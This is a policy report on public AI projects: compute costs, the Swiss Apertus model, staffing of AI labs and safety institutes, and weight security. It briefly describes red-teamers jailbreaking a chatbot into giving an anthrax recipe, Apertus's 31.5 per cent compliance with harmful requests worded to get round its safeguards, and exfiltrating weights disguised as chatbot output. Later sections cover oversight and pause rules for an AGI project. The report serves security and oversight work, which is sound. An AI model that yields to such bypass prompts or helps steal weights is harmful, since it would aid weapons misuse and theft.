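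Two warning signs for a buyer are a supplier that quotes a price but no delivery date, and an export licence that covers only part of the order. Prices can also change after a parliament has approved the funding. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending to higher memory chip prices.

**Grid connection.** At the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, reaching 1 GW took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. The fastest builders often do not wait for a grid connection. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to generate their own power off-grid. A government that has promised clean electricity, or that has little gas, may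 not be able to do the same.

A country's generating capacity also limits what it can host. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 GW would be about a quarter of Japan's capacity, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. Each of these countries could host a few gigawatt-scale sites, but not a project on the scale of Berg and Ho's.

Receiving the chips before the power is available is an expensive mistake, because the capital charge for the middle project in the table is $1.8 million a day whether or not the machines are on. Long before the chips arrive, the project's managers can compare their delivery date with the date on which the utility expects to energise the substation. If the power is going to arrive after the chips, they should delay the chips.

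In Epoch AI's model, a 1 GW data centre costs about $7 billion a year if its computing equipment needs replacing every seven years, and $13 billion if it needs replacing every three. A finance ministry will be tempted to approve a budget that assumes seven years, because that makes the project look affordable. If researchers who can use the public machine for free start asking for grants to rent newer chips elsewhere, the machine is ageing faster than its accounts assume.

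## Making a public model: what government-backed efforts have delivered

The language models that governments have paid for so far are much smaller than the projects costed above. The best documented is Apertus, the Swiss model that Sanders and Schneier cite as an example of a public baseline. It took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a third as many as GPT-4 and 4 per cent of what a 25,000-chip research cluster could do in 100 days.

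### Apertus

Researchers at two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which granted them time on its Alps computer in Lugano. Swisscom (2025), the national telecoms company, announced the launch in September 2025. The model came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use.

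*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main run of the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. At 81 cents to $2 per useful GPU-hour, that would cost a public owner roughly $5–12 million, excluding staff, trial runs and interruptions. Each chip reached about 31 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed (6 × 70 billion weights × 723 tokens a second ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, out of 9.9 × 10¹⁴). Switching to 8-bit numbers made training 26 per cent faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the model's errors jumped and the team switched back.

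The training data contained 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it in languages other than English. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay away. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, but the Swiss team applied the largest sites' January 2025 files to copies going back to 2013 and deleted the blocked pages. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones. Pages from sites without such a file stayed in. The team also masked email addresses and bank account numbers, and dropped the most toxic 5 per cent of web documents in each of nine languages.

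To stop the model reproducing passages from its sources word for word, the developers left about 2 per cent of the tokens out of the training signal. They tested this by planting extracts from old books in the data up to 128 times. The model reproduced them no better than extracts that were not in the data. The method failed for some famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. These appear online in slightly different layouts, so a word left out of the training signal in one copy was included in another.

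Apertus did well on languages and poorly on maths and code. The 70-billion-parameter base model beat every other model in the comparison on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common sense. The chat versions translated Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages, better than Meta's Llama 3.3. But on competition maths, the larger chat version scored 31 per cent, against 60 for Llama 3.3 and 68 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which were nine and twelve months old when Apertus was released.

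The comparison left out the leading closed models. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company, estimated in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Artificialy builds services on Apertus, so he has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the gap.

Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team trained the existing larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller on another 4 trillion. The team also added images, audio and an optional mode in which the model reasons before answering. The larger base model's average score on reasoning, maths and code rose from 43 to 58 per cent. OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion weights from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, scored 68, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 27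 billion, scored 83. In a test of calling software tools, the larger Apertus came within 1.5 points of Llama 3.3, which was by then 19 months old. The smaller Apertus compares better with its rivals, having followed instructions more reliably than any other model of its size in the tests, including those from Meta and Alibaba.

### Who uses it

Public AI lets anyone try the smaller model on its chat site without logging in (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). CSCS runs a service for Swiss academics (CSCS, 2026), and the hosting company Infomaniak sells access, as the Zurich digital agency Liip notes. People can also download the weights and run the model themselves.

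Apertus had passed four million downloads by its first anniversary, but downloads do not measure use. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions, including one from AI Singapore for Southeast Asian languages.

The canton of Ticino seems to be the best fit for Apertus so far. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that Artificialy adapted the smaller model to translate the canton's documents. The migration office benefits most, because it handles confidential papers in several languages. In Basel, journalists at Bajour use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. Liip tested it in a service that answers citizens' questions but has not yet used it for a client. Even version 1.5 lags behind commercial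 models on Liip's main criterion, which is whether the sources support every part of an answer.

### OpenEuroLLM and other public models

OpenEuroLLM, an EU project to build open models in all the official EU languages, has a budget of €37.4 million and 20 partners, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. It has produced less than Switzerland's Apertus project. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) listed new datasets, a shared data catalogue and reference models with 2 billion weights. Training one of these models on 4 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations, less than 1 per cent of the number used to train Apertus.

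The OpenEuroLLM project got its computing time late. In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it had secured more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers. That is more than the main Apertus run used, though the hours are not directly comparable because the machines have different chips. The project's leader, Jan Hajič, still expected to need more. In March 2026 the partners planned to release a model with 8 billion weights "by next summer" and a larger one after it. Several of the experiments on OpenEuroLLM's Hugging Face page in May appear to be adaptations of OLMo 3.

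Smaller European teams have released larger models. EuroLLM-22B came out in December 2025 with funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM*. It covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, and its developers published their web and instruction data. In Xu and colleagues' tests, its base model averaged 49 per cent on reasoning, maths and code, 9 points below the larger Apertus 1.5.

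The Latvian company Tilde used European Commission funding and the Finnish supercomputer LUMI to train a model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a training schedule that alternates between equal amounts of text in each language and the languages' natural proportions, so that English does not dominate the training data at the expense of languages like Latvian. Tilde warned that this first model could not yet follow instructions, and planned to turn it into a specialised translation system.

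Several national programmes have also published small models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put them through the same tests as the smaller Apertus in 2025:

| Model | Main backer | Exam questions in English (MMLU), % | Exam questions in many languages, % | School maths, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Swiss public universities | 60.9 | 55.7 | 62.9 |
| ALLaM 7B (preview) | Saudi government | 62.9 | 50.6 | 58.2 |
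| Salamandra 7B | Spanish public supercomputing centre | 52.4 | 43.1 | 22.7 |
| Teuken 7B | German government | 49.0 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Minerva 7B | Italian public research | 30.7 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 72.4 | 57.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 79.1 | 64.0 | 89.5 |

None of the public models matches Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, although Apertus comes within two points on the multilingual questions. The models differ in age and purpose. Minerva's developers, for example, focused on Italian, so these tests probably understate its ability.

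### Why the public models lag

Apertus's data rules probably hurt its performance, as people who work with the model often say. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that fully open developers cannot use some data, and that performance suffers. But removing the blocked pages reduced Apertus's web text by only 4 to 8 per cent. OLMo 3's developers also publish their training data, and their model does better than Apertus at reasoning, maths and code with less than half the weights. A greater disadvantage may be that public projects never had material such as licensed books and the conversations of a company's own customers.

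Some of the gap comes from differences in training after pretraining. Apertus 1.0's developers noted that most of its rivals had undergone additional reinforcement learning, which is known to improve maths and code. Version 1.5 added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and its reasoning mode raised the smaller model's maths scores by up to 20 points. A public project that spends its whole budget on pretraining will produce a model like Tilde's first, which most people cannot use as it stands.

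Post-training can also make a public model depend on private ones. The Swiss team wrote a public charter of principles for Apertus, then used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score possible answers by how well they followed it. Qwen3's scores therefore helped determine how the charter was applied in practice.

Documentation is extra work that a company can skip, but the Apertus team published its data-preparation scripts, training code and intermediate versions of the model. The European Open Source AI Index confirms that outsiders can get the weights from many stages of training. AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because its researchers needed to know exactly what data had gone into the model.

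Running the model is cheap by comparison. One commercial reseller charges €0.70 for every million tokens a user sends to the larger Apertus 1.5 and €2.80 for every million it generates. At those prices, serving someone who uses 10,000 tokens a day would cost between about €3 and €10 a year. Finding those users and learning from them is harder. Liip's test service got Zurich's population wrong partly because its search software had fetched an old figure. A team that mainly publishes weights has to wait for others to report such failures.

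### Keeping one open model near the frontier

In 2025 Bertelsmann Stiftung proposed that governments ensure there is always at least one fully open model, with published data and code, whose abilities approach those of the best proprietary systems. It called this a "capstone model" and wanted smaller specialised models alongside it. Apertus does not meet this goal, and Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said at the release of version 1.5 that it was not about competing with companies' frontier models.

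OLMo 3 comes closer, but the Allen Institute, a private non-profit, built it. Bertelsmann Stiftung ranks AI projects on six levels of publicness. It puts OLMo on the fifth, because it relies on commercial computers, and Spain's Alia programme on the sixth, because its data, models and computers are all public. Alia's Salamandra scored 23 per cent on school maths in the Swiss tests, against 84 per cent for the OLMo model of the same size. A government that cares more about having a good open model than about owning it might do better to give the Allen Institute computing time.

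Companies already publish model weights, though usually without the training data. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months, compared with Magnolfi's figure of two years for Apertus at launch. A hospital that wants a capable model on its own computers would therefore do better to start with a company's. Slator, which covers the translation industry, reports that the European Commission similarly built its own model for the EU's 24 official languages on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral.

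A public model still has some advantages over company weights, because researchers can trace a behaviour back to the training data and an agency can check that the developers respected opt-outs. Language coverage is a weaker reason to build one than it was. On Xu and colleagues' multilingual tests, the smaller Apertus 1.5 base model scores slightly higher on average than the 9-billion version of Qwen3.5 (49.5 against 48.3 per cent), but the larger Apertus model has fallen behind Qwen's 27-billion version (52.3 against 53.6).

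Public models are also insurance in case companies stop publishing weights. Existing copies of their models would keep working, so the harm would come gradually as those copies became outdated. A public model two years behind would not be much of a replacement. A team that has already trained a model and could train a better one with more chips is more valuable insurance.

A more capable open model would also carry a greater risk of misuse. In one test, the smaller Apertus 1.5 complied with only 1.3 per cent of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5 per cent of those worded to get round its safeguards. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away. Xu and colleagues say that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability. A fully open model near the frontier would not have that protection, and its developers could not recall it.

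### Judging a project after two years

A government can judge a public model by four measures, provided it sets the targets before work starts. Otherwise the project's managers can pick whichever number looks best, often the number of downloads.

| Measure | How to work it out | Apertus after about a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Age of the oldest private model that does as well on the tasks users need | About 19 months on calling tools, but ahead of Llama 3.3 on Romansh |
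| Cost per user served | Yearly cost of training, staff and serving, divided by regular users | Four million downloads, which do not show how many people use it |
| Reuse by others | Outside deployments still running after a year, and adapted versions in regular use | At least 70 deployments and 100 adapted versions, not all necessarily in regular use |
| Independence from a single supplier | What would stop if any one supplier withdrew | Several hosts can run it, but the team trained it on Nvidia chips |

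The cost per user depends mostly on the number of users. Suppose a model that costs $12 million to train is replaced after two years, and staff and serving cost another $10 million a year. The total is $16 million a year, or $1,600 per user with 10,000 regular users and $16 with a million. The higher cost can still be worthwhile for a small group with no good alternative, which may include officials who handle confidential files in Romansh.

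It is easier to avoid depending on one chip maker when running a model than when training one. Tilde avoided Nvidia by training on the LUMI supercomputer, which has AMD chips, but it then depended on AMD. A project can reduce this dependence by testing its training software on a second type of chip before it needs to switch.

The capability gap has to be measured at least twice, because the best models keep improving. Apertus will be two years old in September 2027, and version 2.0 is on its roadmap for that year. If the new version is still about two years behind the best American models, the Swiss team will have improved its model as fast as the American companies did, using a small fraction of their computing power.

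## Hiring and keeping the people

The researchers who trained Apertus already worked for Swiss universities. A government that starts a new laboratory, or a new body to test private models, has to compete for most of its staff with companies that pay several times as much.

### Builders and overseers

The two kinds of organisation need many of the same professions, but in different numbers.

| Role | In a laboratory that builds models | In a body that oversees developers |
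|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | Run pretraining on thousands of chips and fix what breaks | A few, to run small experiments and check what developers say about training |
| Data-centre operators | Keep the power, cooling and networks working | Few or none, if it rents computing |
| Evaluators | Test each version of one model | The largest group, testing every developer's models |
| Security staff | Protect the weights | Protect companies' secrets and test whether models can hack |
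| Subject specialists | Improve the model's medicine, law or languages | Judge whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon |
| Lawyers | Handle copyright, privacy and licences | Negotiate access to models and enforce any rules |
| Buyers | Order chips, electricity and buildings | Order computing and outside expertise |

An overseer also needs people to organise the specialists. In summer 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised two such roles, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* and *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*.

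The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes four experts at UK AISI asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then the newest ChatGPT model. The team reports such weaknesses to the AI companies, which try to fix them.

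Evaluators, security engineers and subject specialists could move between a builder and an overseer without much retraining. Pretraining requires more distinct experience. Adjusting models on a few hundred chips does not teach someone how to keep a training run going on 50,000, and few people outside the frontier companies have done that. A government that hires evaluators now, partly so that it could build a model later, would still lack some of the most important staff.

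### Headcount and pay

The UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, according to its notice for a new director, and a budget of about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Most technical offers at the AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*. Each package combines a base salary with a "technical allowance". At the top, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level. An older notice, preserved in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, gives the same maximum with a base of £68,770. The institute has since raised the base and cut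 the allowance by the same amount, so its best-paid specialists have gained only a slightly larger pension. It may be keeping the combined salary and allowance below £150,000 because public salaries above that level have traditionally needed a minister's approval.

This is generous by British public standards. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, recently advertised a two-year post at £45,505–£51,465 that required candidates to be eligible for the highest ordinary level of security clearance. A team leader's post there offered £70,179–£85,000.

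The US counterpart is CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the US centre, so CAISSI may have around 30. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its 2026 funding at $10 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million.

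US federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, and most employees are capped at just under $200,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* says that new PhDs who join an AI company often get twice that cap.

UK AISI's maximum salary is only about $193,000, so pay limits alone cannot explain why CAISI is so much smaller. CAISI's $10 million budget explains more. If each employee earns $250,000 and benefits and overheads add a third, the budget covers 30 people and leaves nothing for computing. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law would provide $20 million a year, but he thinks it needs about $100 million. On the same assumptions, $100 million would cover 200 people and leave a third for everything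 else.

The EU AI Office, which enforces the European rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy officials. It hires technical specialists mostly as contract staff, whose pay starts at roughly €50,000 a year before allowances.

OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025. Anthropic's job postings that year offered research engineers salaries of very roughly $300,000 to $560,000, plus shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, although a few very large grants can raise the average well above what most employees receive.

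Companies usually hand over shares in stages, often over four years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. An engineer with a salary of $400,000 and a four-year grant of shares worth $2 million would earn $900,000 a year, or $1.4 million if the share price doubles. The stock offerings that AI companies have made or prepared in 2026 turn hard-to-sell shares into something close to cash, which makes a government salary look worse. But they also leave some experienced engineers rich enough not to care about salary. A public laboratory might do well to approach those people just after they become free to sell.

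### The payroll of a 200-person laboratory

UK AISI's pay scale allows a fairly realistic estimate, because its base salaries are close to ordinary civil-service pay. The staff numbers below are an assumption.

| Level | People | Base salary alone | Highest package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | £39,850 | £75,000 |
| 4 | 50 | £47,355 | £95,000 |
| 5 | 60 | £61,620 | £115,000 |
| 6 | 40 | £74,605 | £135,000 |
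| 7 | 20 | £74,605 | £145,000 |
| Yearly salaries | 200 | £11.7 million | £22.2 million |
| With employer pensions | 200 | £15.1 million | £25.6 million |

Paying the same 200 people $500,000 each, the figure used earlier for the staff of a near-frontier project, would cost $100 million, or about £75 million. Matching OpenAI's average share-based pay as well would add another $300 million.

The laboratory needs to pay company salaries to only some of its staff. If the government paid £375,000 to each of the 40 people who are hardest to recruit and UK AISI's top rates to the other 160, the bill would be about £34 million. The drawback is that a senior evaluator on £135,000 might work beside a training engineer on nearly three times as much.

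All these sums are small compared with the $660 million a year that a near-frontier project would spend on chips and buildings. A government that can afford those can also afford the staff, but it may still refuse to pay them this much, because voters and other civil servants will notice an engineer who earns more than twice as much as the prime minister.

### Ways round the limits

British law normally requires the civil service to fill jobs through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the commission relaxed this rule for UK AISI, which was trying to recruit people used to starting a job about a week after applying. Under "Class Approvals", the institute could hire a small number of specialists without open competition, provided the jobs were of an agreed kind and candidates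 went through several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission allowed more of these hires as the institute improved its reporting, and has since extended the scheme to other organisations.

Special authority makes hiring faster but less fair to outsiders, because the jobs don't have to be advertised and people who already know the team are more likely to hear about them. The commission publishes the most senior exceptions, which helps with the appointments that matter most. The exceptions are also meant to bring in skills for a fixed period, so the institute may have to recruit again when it ends.

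A contractor-operated laboratory avoids civil-service rules because the contractor employs its scientists. General Groves used this arrangement to build the atomic bomb, and the Energy Department still uses it at Oak Ridge, where the contractor is UT-Battelle. Lockwood considers these laboratories the better model. He thinks bringing their work inside the government would add compliance costs and oversight and make them less agile.

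The contractor can pay more than a department, but in 2025 it could charge the government at most $671,000 for any one employee's pay. That limit would cover most of the salaries in Anthropic's notices, though the contractor cannot offer shares that might multiply in value. The government also pays the contractor a fee and has less direct authority over the staff, so it needs its own experts to judge the work. The arrangement suits a builder better than an overseer, because an overseer may need to use legal powers that a contractor should not hold.

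Another option is to ask people to serve for a few years, since many will accept lower pay for that long but not for decades. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that he wanted CAISSI to attract talented people for "tours of duty". The US Tech Force, a federal scheme for people early in their careers, offers two-year posts.

But short terms waste a lot of time. Suppose a recruit spends the first six months getting clearance and learning the job, and the last three looking for the next one. A two-year term then yields 15 months of full work, or just over 60 per cent of the time, while a four-year term yields 81 per cent. A 200-person laboratory on two-year terms would also have to replace 100 people every year. That turnover is tolerable for testing, where each project is fairly short, but it would be more damaging to a training team, whose members learn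 a lot from the failures of previous runs.

Companies can also lend staff. A seconded engineer brings recent knowledge of how a frontier laboratory works, and the government may not have to pay the full salary. However, an evaluator who expects to return to OpenAI has a reason to go easy on OpenAI's models, and perhaps to be hard on Anthropic's. Keeping the evaluator away from both companies' models would solve that problem, but there are so few frontier developers that little would be left to test. Secondees are better suited to jobs such as building shared test software or training public staff.

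US law makes it harder to second staff from companies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profits, but not from ordinary companies. *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists guest researcher arrangements alongside federal jobs. Federal employees also have to stay out of decisions that affect a company whose shares they own. A recruit from a developer may have to sell their shares in it first, which is easier once the company is publicly listed.

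In a fellowship, a university or foundation pays someone to work in government for a year or two. The government gets the help almost free, but the outside body chooses the fellows and may have views about what the government should do. In 2023 Politico criticised fellowships in Washington funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Publishing who pays each fellow, and keeping fellows out of decisions about their funder's interests, would answer some of that criticism.

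Security clearance can undo this effort to hire quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* says that the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest at least ten. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but an American straight out of university would normally have to wait years for access to the most sensitive material. Some jobs need no national security vetting, so the institute can start new hires on unclassified work while it processes their clearance, provided managers keep the classified work separate. Faster vetting would widen the choice of recruits but increase the chance of letting in a spy.

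### Whether a mission can replace a salary

Sitaraman and Pascal expect the government to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood calls this "patently absurd". He says he believes in the public mission more than most people in Big Tech do, but that no one able to build leading AI systems is affordable by an ordinary taxpayer's standards. He also doesn't think the government can train its own experts and keep them, because they will notice what companies pay.

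He thinks that, even with more money, the government will lose more technical people than it gains until it has competitive total pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its highest performers.

UK AISI's recruitment goes against part of this. It has hired more than 100 technical staff without offering competitive pay. One of them, Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who went to Harvard, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco and leads the team that attacks chatbots. The institute's careers page recently listed no open technical roles, so it does not appear to have a backlog of unfilled jobs. Sitaraman and Pascal are right that a mission attracts good people for much less than companies pay, but "affordable" is too strong, since the institute's top salaries are nearly twice the ordinary civil-service salary.

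It is less clear whether the AI Security Institute can keep its people. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as the former research director. Jade Leung, its chief technology adviser, stayed in government. She became the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to the AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

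Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that several of the institute's employees took sick leave because of stress. The causes included the tight schedule for testing unreleased models and fear of what those models might do. A former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can produce a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. This supports Lockwood's point about the importance of the workplace and suggests that a strong mission can itself wear people out. But employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported similar strain, so it is not unique to government. Comparing the institute's yearly turnover with the companies' would give better evidence than these individual cases.

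American experience suggests that governments can attract technical staff but then fail to support them. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps received more than 14,000 applications for 50 positions, many from employees of companies such as Meta and Google, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. The total does not show how many applicants were well qualified. The corps has reportedly since disbanded.

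The Treasury, which now relies heavily on Tech Force recruits, has lost nearly 2,200 IT managers since the start of Trump's second term, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*. PYMNTS quotes Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam asking how the administration can recruit technologists after firing so many. Job security used to be one of the few things a government could offer that a start-up could not. According to Transformer, establishing CAISSI in law might make it more stable and so help it attract people. CAISSI needs that stability now because it has no permanent leader and the White House is taking three of its senior officials.

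None of this shows that a government could recruit a frontier training team. UK AISI can offer its staff early access to several companies' models, which no single company can. A public laboratory would offer training engineers a smaller cluster, a weaker model and lower pay than they already have. Lockwood's scepticism is therefore more justified about hiring people to build models than about hiring people to oversee them. A laboratory could partly make up for these disadvantages by letting researchers publish work that a company would keep secret, which is probably part of the appeal of a project like Apertus.

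### Using AI to do some of the work

AI systems now write much of the code at leading developers and run some of the experiments, so a public body may need fewer people than these comparisons suggest. How many fewer depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If that share is a and AI makes it k times faster, the staff needed for the same output falls to

(1 − a) + a / k

of the original number. Suppose AI speeds up 60 per cent of the work fivefold. The laboratory then needs 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52 of its staff, or 104 people instead of 200. Even if AI did its share instantly, 80 people would still have to negotiate with companies, look after the machines, check the results and decide what to do about them.

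The savings would probably come mostly from needing fewer junior programmers, who are the cheapest to employ. Testing still needs experienced people, because automated tests can miss dangerous behaviour that a person would recognise. Companies also use the same AI systems to produce models faster, which gives an overseer more to test.

To replace staff in this way, a government needs dependable access to very good models. Ordinary commercial accounts are unsuitable for much of the work, because an evaluator who pastes Google's confidential documents into a model run by OpenAI is disclosing them to a competitor. Classified material raises the same problem, so the model has to run on computers the government controls or in a sealed environment the supplier cannot see into. Evaluators of hacking and biological risks would also need versions without the usual safeguards, since a model that refuses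 to discuss an attack cannot help test for it.

Companies are willing to supply some of this. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in model credits to support British biosecurity work. The full amount would equal nearly eight years' pay for the laboratory's 200 staff at UK AISI's top rates. Both companies would be making this very large gift to a government that tests their models.

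A testing body that had replaced half its staff with one company's AI could also lose half its capacity if its access to that AI stopped. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported in September that UK AISI had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, and that the White House had apparently asked both companies to hold back their next models until American officials had tested them.

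Using two suppliers is safer than using one, and evaluators should avoid relying on a company's model to judge its successor, because the two may share blind spots. The safest fallback is a published model run on the government's own machines. It would lag a few months behind the best closed models, which hardly matters for writing test software but might matter for finding flaws in a more capable model.

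## Securing the project, deciding when to stop and preventing misuse

A government that trained a more powerful model than any available for public download, and kept it private, would have to protect it from theft, recognise when further work had become too dangerous, and stop the people in charge from using it to seize power. These duties can conflict. For example, secrecy makes the model harder to steal but also makes abuse easier to hide.

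### Protecting the weights

Training a frontier model can cost billions, but stealing one only requires copying a file. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Because the owner still has the original, they may not notice the theft, and they cannot get the copy back.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the leading intelligence services, and level 5 the operations those services care about most. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same title that the report identifies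 38 ways of attacking the weights and estimates which attackers could manage each one.

A laboratory can start by moving every copy of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that some developers still had weights on researchers' laptops. The strictest protection includes networks with no outside connection and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but three months at 1 megabit per second.

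A limit on how fast data can leave suits a research laboratory better than a public chatbot. A chatbot that gave ten million people 10,000 tokens each per day would send out about 400 gigabytes of text daily. A thief who disguised the weights as answers would need only two and a half days of that traffic to extract them.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines level 5 as security that could "plausibly" defeat attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. No laboratory can be sure it has reached that level, because it cannot test itself against methods it doesn't know about. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to keep out a determined state without government help.

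This is an argument for government help, but not necessarily for government ownership. Governments also sometimes fail to keep their own secrets. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and other attackers used one of them in ransomware that disrupted British hospitals.

Methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. It lists 44 ways of obtaining such knowledge and proposes five more security levels for protecting it. Staff who leave take their knowledge of the methods with them, and short appointments would make this more common. A laboratory could forbid departing staff to join a competitor, but fewer people would then apply.

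A laboratory built like this could publish very little of what the Apertus team published. It would lose outside researchers who might find its mistakes, and recruitment would be even harder. It could still publish safety tests while keeping its training methods secret, although a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Foreign membership also makes secrecy harder, since a government that helps pay for a model will want its own experts to inspect it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes putting work on verifying international agreements outside the secure core, where foreign scientists could join with less vetting.

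### Deciding whether to continue

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what a US government project should prioritize if the government has taken direct control of all AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. She lists three priorities, although she announces four. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to make AI behave as intended (the alignment problem). It should remain able to give up the race if it finds it cannot build AGI safely. It should also plan from the start for what happens afterwards, including how to avoid provoking an attack by a country that fears falling behind.

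She proposes seven safety features:

1. Reporting rules and emergency channels that take warnings from technical staff to the leadership.
2. Pause rules that set out when work must stop and who can stop it.
3. A board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or refuse major steps.
4. Auditors who check whether the safety measures work, and a separate team that estimates the risk.
5. A geopolitics division that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises, such as a theft of the weights or a coup from inside the project.
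6. A verification project that develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
7. A plan for automated research that limits how much authority AI systems get and how far they may speed up the work.

The geopolitics division would be separate from the builders, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The project would limit automation because people need time to check results. If AI made research 30 times faster, reviewers would need at least 30 times as many hours to keep up.

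A country can stop more safely if it can verify that its rivals have stopped too. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a permitted computation leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a forbidden one. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants research into chips that enforce agreed limits themselves. Prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, according to an estimate in one proposal she cites.

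Her rules on reporting, pauses, the board and auditing can be combined into a decision procedure:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What does the project measure? | Dangerous abilities, at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a warning list |
| Who receives the results? | The board, named officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk team |
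| Who can halt training? | Any member of the technical staff, or the president |
| Who can restart it? | The board, if the concern is not resolved lower down |

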